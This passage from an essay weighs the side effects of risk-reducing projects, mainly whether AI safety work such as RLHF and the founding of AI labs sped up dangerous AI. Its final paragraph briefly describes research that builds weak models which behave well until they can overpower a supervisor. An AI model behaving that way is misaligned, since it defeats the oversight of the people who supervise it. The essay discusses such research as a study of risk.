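A second danger is that a programme, once begun, might suddenly stop. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the programme had been offsetting a degree or more of warming when it stopped, most of that warming would arrive within a decade or two, much faster than people and ecosystems could easily adapt. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this is less likely than it sounds, because many countries would have the means and a strong reason to restart the programme within months, and could keep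 spare equipment ready.

Solar geoengineering depends on there still being countries able to run it. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra (2013) considered a war or pandemic that ends the programme by wrecking the societies that run it. The survivors would then have to cope with rapid warming as well. Geoengineering could lower the risk from climate change in most futures while making recovery less likely in those where another catastrophe had already happened. For existential risk, this may be its most important side effect, because it could turn a disaster that people would have recovered from into a permanent one.

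Friederich's example from nuclear policy has a similar structure. Cutting a country's stockpile should make a nuclear war less destructive, but it also leaves the country less able to retaliate, which could tempt an enemy to strike first. The risk of catastrophe is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that a war would be catastrophic. A cut that halves the chance that a war would be catastrophic raises the overall risk only if it more than doubles the chance of war. That seems unlikely for a country that keeps hundreds of well-hidden missiles, but much more plausible for one whose few remaining missiles an enemy could destroy in a single attack.

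### A biased sample

Cases like these are memorable partly because they are ironic. Sagan liked to tell the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve their health. According to Skeptic, the marsh had been keeping their enemies out, and the city fell once the marsh was gone. Stories about towns that drained a marsh and had less disease are rarely told.

This kind of selection can badly distort a rough count. If 5% of protective measures backfire, and a backfire is ten times as likely as a success to become well known, then about a third of the well-known cases will be backfires. An estimate of the backfire rate based on those cases would be nearly seven times too high.

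People also report backfires that didn't happen. Most Colombian accounts of a 1936 land reform claimed that it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. Hirschman checked the historical record and found that the law had "a variety of useful accomplishments to its credit". Sunstein likewise concludes that claims of perversity, futility and jeopardy are often speculation without evidence. Fear of a backfire can also do harm. In 1834 English reformers feared that poor relief would encourage idleness, so they made people enter harsh workhouses to receive it. Hirschman thinks the cruelty of the workhouses discredited the reformers' argument for decades.

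There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers find side effects only if they look for them, and they mostly look where they have data. They could test Peltzman's claim because the government records pedestrian deaths separately. If seat-belt laws had slightly changed the chance of a nuclear war, no study of road deaths would have shown it. The seat-belt studies largely avoid the first bias because they cover almost every state that passed a law, not just the notorious ones, but they don't correct for the second.

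### From roads to the far future

How far the road-safety evidence applies elsewhere depends on why a side effect happens. Drivers take more risks because they feel safer, and this tends to limit itself, since a driver who gives up some safety to arrive sooner has no reason to give up more than the belt provided. Pedestrians may still bear some of the added risk. Weaker emission cuts would be a side effect of the same type, but with a looser limit, because the people who relax their efforts are mostly not the people who will suffer from the warming. Still, a partial offset seems a reasonable first guess.

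In asteroid deflection and pathogen research, the same equipment or knowledge that prevents a catastrophe can also cause one. Unlike the harm from seat-belt laws, this harm doesn't depend on anybody feeling safe, and nothing keeps it smaller than the benefit. A harm-to-benefit ratio of 0.2 for seat-belt laws is therefore very little help in judging whether the ratio for a deflection system is 0.1 or 10.

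Hirschman's reason for optimism doesn't apply well to extinction risks either. Researchers could correct Peltzman's estimate because tens of thousands of people died on American roads every year and dozens of states changed their laws at different times. A government that passed a harmful road law could repeal it. People who cause an extinction can't learn from it, so the closest substitute is to record smaller failures, such as laboratory infections that didn't spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that method, and their dispute with Fouchier shows how far estimates can diverge even with such records.

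Past attempts to help the distant future are an even poorer guide. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do the most good in the long run. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because they had no idea how much good science would do. We can criticise their plan because we know what happened in the following centuries, but nobody can yet check our own plans this way.

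The cases do support looking for a version of the project that keeps most of the benefit and drops the part that could be used for harm. Astronomers can map asteroids without building anything that moves them. Virologists can study how flu spreads using weakened strains or single proteins that can't cause a pandemic. Where such a version exists, choosing it lowers the effect ratio, even if nobody knows what the original ratio was.

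## Side effects of AI safety work

People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, find it much harder than astronomers do to separate the protection from the danger. An AI system that reliably does what its users want is safer, but it is also a better product, which brings in money for building stronger systems. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that safety researchers advanced AI so much over the past decade that the distinction between safety research and ordinary AI research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo worked at two leading AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, and counts himself among the people who made mistakes.

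### How safety work could raise the risk

The most direct side effect of safety work is to make AI more useful. By 2021 some safety researchers at OpenAI were working on WebGPT, a language model (a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text) that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers the safety argument as roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Leo Gao, who was also at OpenAI, commented on Ngo's post that the safety argument was obviously bad and that Gao had said so at the time.

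Safety advocates have also helped found AI companies. A company that wants to set an example on safety needs strong models to study and sell, so it has to compete, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

Safety work can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Training may remove the behaviour users complain about but leave faults nobody notices. A respected safety team can make its employer look more careful than it is, which helps the employer recruit for its other work.

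Someone who hears a warning that AI could become the most powerful technology in history may decide to build it first. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. The team was led by Dario Amodei, a safety researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academics that human-level AI was plausible. His post originally said that Amodei had been unwilling to hold the paper back, but Ngo withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that the team had kept it private for about six months.

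Better products, new companies and publicity do most of their harm by making dangerous AI arrive sooner, so we can measure that harm in days of lost preparation. The harm from false reassurance is harder to measure, because it depends on what people would have done if they had stayed worried.

### What a day is worth

Suppose a project cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in a million, so *a* is 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that each day by which dangerous AI arrives sooner adds 10⁻⁵ to that probability, because researchers and governments have one day less to prepare. Both numbers are invented. The project breaks even if it speeds AI up by a tenth of a day:

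10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁵ per day) = 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours

| Speed-up | Added risk (u) | Effect ratio (u/a) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 2.4 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 1 day | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 1 week | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 |

At 10⁻⁵ per day, an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by about 0.37 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1%, the lower limit in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, couldn't accept that rate, because a hundred days of preparation would then remove the entire risk.

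We can avoid this problem by expressing both effects as fractions of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of safety work removes 1% of it. If an extra year of preparation would remove 10%, the $1 billion of work can speed AI up by about a tenth of a year, or 37 days, before it does more harm than good. The answer is the same whether the total risk is 0.1% or 20%. (It does assume that the catastrophes on each side are equally bad.)

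Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying that it advances safety more than it advances AI's capabilities. The forum post *a note about differential technological development* rejects this defence because some research has to happen in sequence. In its example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, is 26 years away, and one strand of safety research takes 25 years however many people work on it. Bringing AGI forward by two years would then be fatal, no matter how much other safety research was completed in return.

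Taken literally, this example implies that losing the first year is harmless but losing one more day is disastrous. But nobody knows how long the research will take. If it is equally likely to finish on any day in a 30-year period that includes the arrival of AGI, each lost day has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being the one that makes the research too late. Because of this uncertainty, each lost day adds a small, fairly steady risk of catastrophe, here about 9 × 10⁻⁵ if AGI without the research would certainly be catastrophic.

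Some days before dangerous AI arrives may be worth more than others, though. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. He also thinks that early progress uses up easy gains and so makes later progress slower and less abrupt. People in the field call such gains an "overhang" while they remain unused. Suppose a technique shortens the early stage of AI development by 35 days but lengthens the last stage by five. Dangerous AI arrives 30 days sooner, but the technique still helps if a day in the last stage is worth more than seven earlier ones.

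Ngo objects that people used this argument to speed up whichever part of AI development they wanted to work on, while assuming that some other part would slow progress later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster work on algorithms would leave less of an overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the computing power available. Ngo adds that many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI systems will soon improve their own software without more chips, in which case a chip shortage won't protect anyone.

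A commenter replied that even self-improving software would advance more slowly with fewer chips. Another thought it more likely that investment in chips would be growing fastest just as the last stage began, which would make the earlier acceleration very badly timed. The overhang argument is coherent, but it works only if the last stage lengthens enough to make up for the days lost before it, and its defenders haven't estimated either number.

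### The dispute over human feedback

The longest-running argument about a particular technique concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers train the model to give answers that the second program scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and in 2023 he published a defence of his decision to do so.

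He thinks that researchers make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that they can't study how RLHF fails until somebody has built it. More ambitious methods also use RLHF's machinery. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide, and are trained on the judge's decisions.

Christiano doesn't think that RLHF sped AI up by much. Developers could have trained models to imitate good examples, which he says works nearly as well, and somebody would have tried RLHF eventually. Safety researchers are also a small share of the people working on AI, and most of them aren't trying to make it more powerful. He made what he called a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent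 during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, disagreed. Habryka saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that had attracted far less attention. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka estimated that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research.

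Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable, partly because he took it to be about OpenAI's value. After Habryka explained that it was a share of all investment in AI, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion for 2023, Christiano said he could probably accept an extra $10 billion, an increase of 2–5%. If progress were proportional to spending, one year of that increase would bring AI forward by 7 to 18 days. Christiano expected less than a week, because extra money buys less and less progress.

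They still disagreed about the total effect of ChatGPT. Christiano thought that its release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money was going to companies that were trying to build AGI, and because a race between two huge corporations might have worse effects than the money alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. If each day adds 10⁻⁵ to the risk, as in the invented example, the estimates translate as follows:

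| What sped AI up | Speed-up | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, by his estimate | a few days | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ChatGPT's release, by Christiano's estimate | 1–4 weeks | 0.7–2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ChatGPT, by Habryka's estimate | 8–16 weeks | 5.6–11 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RLHF's share of that, at half | 4–8 weeks | 2.8–5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

So Habryka's figure for RLHF is roughly 10 to 20 times Christiano's figure for his own work. Much of the gap depends on how good developers could have made a chatbot without RLHF. Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment that compared a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained with RLHF, to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Raters preferred the smaller model's answers. A colleague pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please those same raters, so the result probably overstates the benefit. Ngo accepted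 that this might greatly reduce the factor of 100.

Microsoft provided another test in early 2023, when it released a Bing chatbot that sometimes gave unhinged replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither test is conclusive, but Habryka raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after hearing that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

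There is less evidence about the other half of the calculation, how much RLHF reduced the risk. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a plan for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and they justified RLHF as the first step. Ngo says the next step mostly never came. Christiano conceded that methods such as debate needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He regarded this as the best argument that the work did little good, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and done something else in the meantime.

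Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, is more positive. Marks points out that today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that many write out their reasoning in language people can read. Safety research probably contributed to both. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck.

When a critic told Christiano that RLHF must have been harmful if it had sped up AI at all, he replied that the harm "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". That is the right test, but he and Habryka estimated only the speed-up. If each day of speed-up is as harmful as a 10⁻⁵ increase in the risk, Christiano's work would have had to lower the risk by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to be worthwhile by his own figures. By Habryka's figures, RLHF as a whole would have had to lower it by about ten times as much. Nobody has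 shown whether either standard was met.

### Founding the companies

Christiano told Habryka that the main argument for a harmful effect was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all, which had nothing to do with RLHF. Other critics object more broadly that safety advocates helped to found the companies that train those models.

Scott Alexander recounted the founding of three AI companies on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), co-founded DeepMind. Alexander speculates that the founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, where they could take their time checking their work instead of racing. OpenAI's founders also talked about safety, but by starting a second company they probably started the race. Sam Altman, one of those founders, had said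 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from people who liked its promise to put safety first.

The argument that this did great harm depends on how slowly everyone else was moving. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged the company to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders also turned their researchers down, and Chinese companies treated large models as a sideline. Hao concludes that only OpenAI could have started the boom. Some critics within the safety movement argue that if the movement is responsible for the three companies, its efforts to recruit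 and train people have probably done much more harm than good so far.

Ngo thinks Hao goes too far, because computing power was getting steadily cheaper and somebody would eventually have trained such models. One commenter on his post estimated that the safety community sped up AI development by at most two to four years. If each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, two years remove about 19% and four years about 34%. On those assumptions, the movement's other work would need to have cut the risk by between a fifth and a third to offset the acceleration.

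The movement's defenders think the rest of its work may have achieved that. They say that without the movement, dangerous AI would have arrived only somewhat later, and the world would have faced it "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". Habryka made the most careful version of this point, despite being very critical of RLHF. Habryka argued that if we blame the movement for everything the companies did, we should also credit it with everything else that followed from its warnings, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously before most people had heard of it. Habryka thinks the total effect is quite plausibly negative, but not obviously so.

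Alexander's defence was about which company leads. He argued that shaming AI companies would mostly slow down those that respond to shame, and asked whether we would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. With the same assumption about preparation, the four extra years would cut the risk by about a third. OpenAI would therefore be the safer choice only if it were at least a third less likely to cause a catastrophe than Facebook would be if both built it in 2040. That is a strong claim, though not an absurd one, about companies under competitive pressure. Alexander himself thought Anthropic would probably become an ordinary AI company eventually. Ngo adds that Amodei, by scaling up models at OpenAI, helped create the race that Anthropic now gives as a reason to keep up.

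### If others would have done it anyway

People who defend their part in this history often say that somebody else would have done the same thing. If so, their part did less good as well as less harm.

Suppose a technique would cut the risk by 10⁻⁶ but also bring dangerous AI forward by 0.05 days, which raises the risk by 5 × 10⁻⁷. The effect ratio, the increase divided by the cut, is 0.5. If there is a 90% chance that another team would have published the same technique at the same time, the expected cut and increase both fall by a factor of ten, to 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the ratio is still 0.5. With a speed-up of 0.2 days, the ratio would be 2 with or without the other team.

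Someone who discounts only the harm by 90% gets a ratio of 0.05 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so both projects look excellent. One of Ngo's critics of the AI companies calls this "a kind of accounting fraud".

An unequal discount can be justified. Companies want to make their products useful, so they might soon have found the commercial half of a technique themselves, while nobody else would have studied its safety. That would favour the project. But companies also want to fix any fault that embarrasses them. Another commenter argued that safety researchers gain little by fixing such faults early, because the companies would have provided that safety benefit anyway and the researchers could have worked on problems that no customer complains about.

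Replaceable actions also have effects, as Christiano pointed out to a critic who thought RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway. Most scientists only make discoveries happen sooner, and here the timing is what we are trying to measure.

A few people held ideas back, and their cases give some idea of how long it takes for someone else to supply what was withheld. A researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most of the field that models give better answers if they write out their reasoning step by step, but didn't publicise it widely. Gao urged EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about the same idea, but now doubts that this made much difference. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, but OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint can't have delayed the boom for long.

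However, Ngo points out that the "somebody else" in these arguments included other researchers motivated by safety. Such researchers were deeply involved in all three of the systems like ChatGPT that companies developed in 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each group could say, with some truth, that another would go ahead without it. Suppose that any one group could have delayed the boom by a month by stopping alone, but that all three together could have delayed it by two years. Their separate effects add up to three months, while their joint effect is 24 months. A researcher deciding alone should count one month, but a community deciding what to approve of should count all 24, so Ngo advises people to choose as though they were choosing for many others as well.

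### Two attempts at measurement

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, measured how closely many models' scores on AI safety tests tracked their general capability. One of the researchers, commenting on Ngo's post, said that about half of the safety tests were highly correlated with general capability, including tests of how well a model matches human preferences. Ren and his colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test report this correlation.

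A high correlation shows that a company could expect to improve its safety score just by building a stronger model, so the score is poor evidence that the company's safety work has achieved anything. The correlation doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable. The finding is therefore more a reason to doubt *a* than to increase *u*. It also comes from models that are now old, and another commenter asked whether anyone had data for models from 2025 and 2026.

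The second measurement concerns a deliberate delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay is at least six weeks. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The forecasters' median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

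That is only 5–7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors continue training. Still, at 10⁻⁵ per day, the delay would lower the risk by 2–3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 to 30 times the benefit of the project in the break-even example. The same conversion should apply to work that speeds AI up. If a safety team's private technique saves its company six weeks, it might bring dangerous AI forward by only a few days. A published technique could bring it forward by much more, because every company can use it.

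Lifland welcomes the delay but thinks it falls far short. His group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because America's lead isn't nearly that long. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. If a short delay made such an agreement even slightly more likely, that could matter more than the two or three days. But Carl Shulman, another researcher, worries that a voluntary pause now could have the side effect of using up willingness to pause later, when a pause would achieve more.

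### From past harm to future work

Even if safety advocates have raised the risk so far, it doesn't follow that they should stop. That past harm will be the same whether or not the next project goes ahead, so the decision should depend on the *a* and *u* of that project.

Some of the earlier side effects are probably much smaller now. Few investors still need to hear from safety researchers that AI is powerful. Five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, so another $10 billion would be a smaller share of the total than it was in 2023.

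Other side effects may have grown, because many safety researchers now train AI systems to help with safety research or to judge work that people can't easily check. Ngo expects both to speed up AI research in general, because a system that is good at safety research will usually be good at other AI research too. Marks, whose team trains systems to judge hard-to-check work, replies that each generation of AI has to help make the next one safe, so even small improvements in today's systems are valuable. A team whose project might bring AI forward by a day would need a strong answer to Ngo, since in the break-even example a single day cancels the benefit of ten such projects.

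People's track records are some evidence of how far to trust their forecasts. Suppose we think it equally likely that safety researchers are good judges, whose projects backfire 20% of the time, or poor ones, whose projects backfire 60% of the time. We would expect 40% of their projects to backfire. If we then learn that one major project did, the chance that they are poor judges rises to 75%, and we should expect half of the remaining projects to backfire. Marks agrees that if the policy Christiano followed turned out to be harmful, that would be a reason to change course, but he isn't convinced that it was harmful. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad either. He is more confident that people who tend to cause the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have much power.

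Some researchers deliberately create small examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a weak model that behaves well until it can overpower an equally weak supervisor. A critic compared this to research on enhanced pathogens. Christiano answered that experiments with such weak systems don't make a takeover more likely, but he accepted that other tests, such as training a model so that researchers can find out how close it is to being dangerous, carry real risks. He thought these tests needed outside oversight because people become attached to their own projects and the researchers who choose dangerous work are often those who worry about it least.
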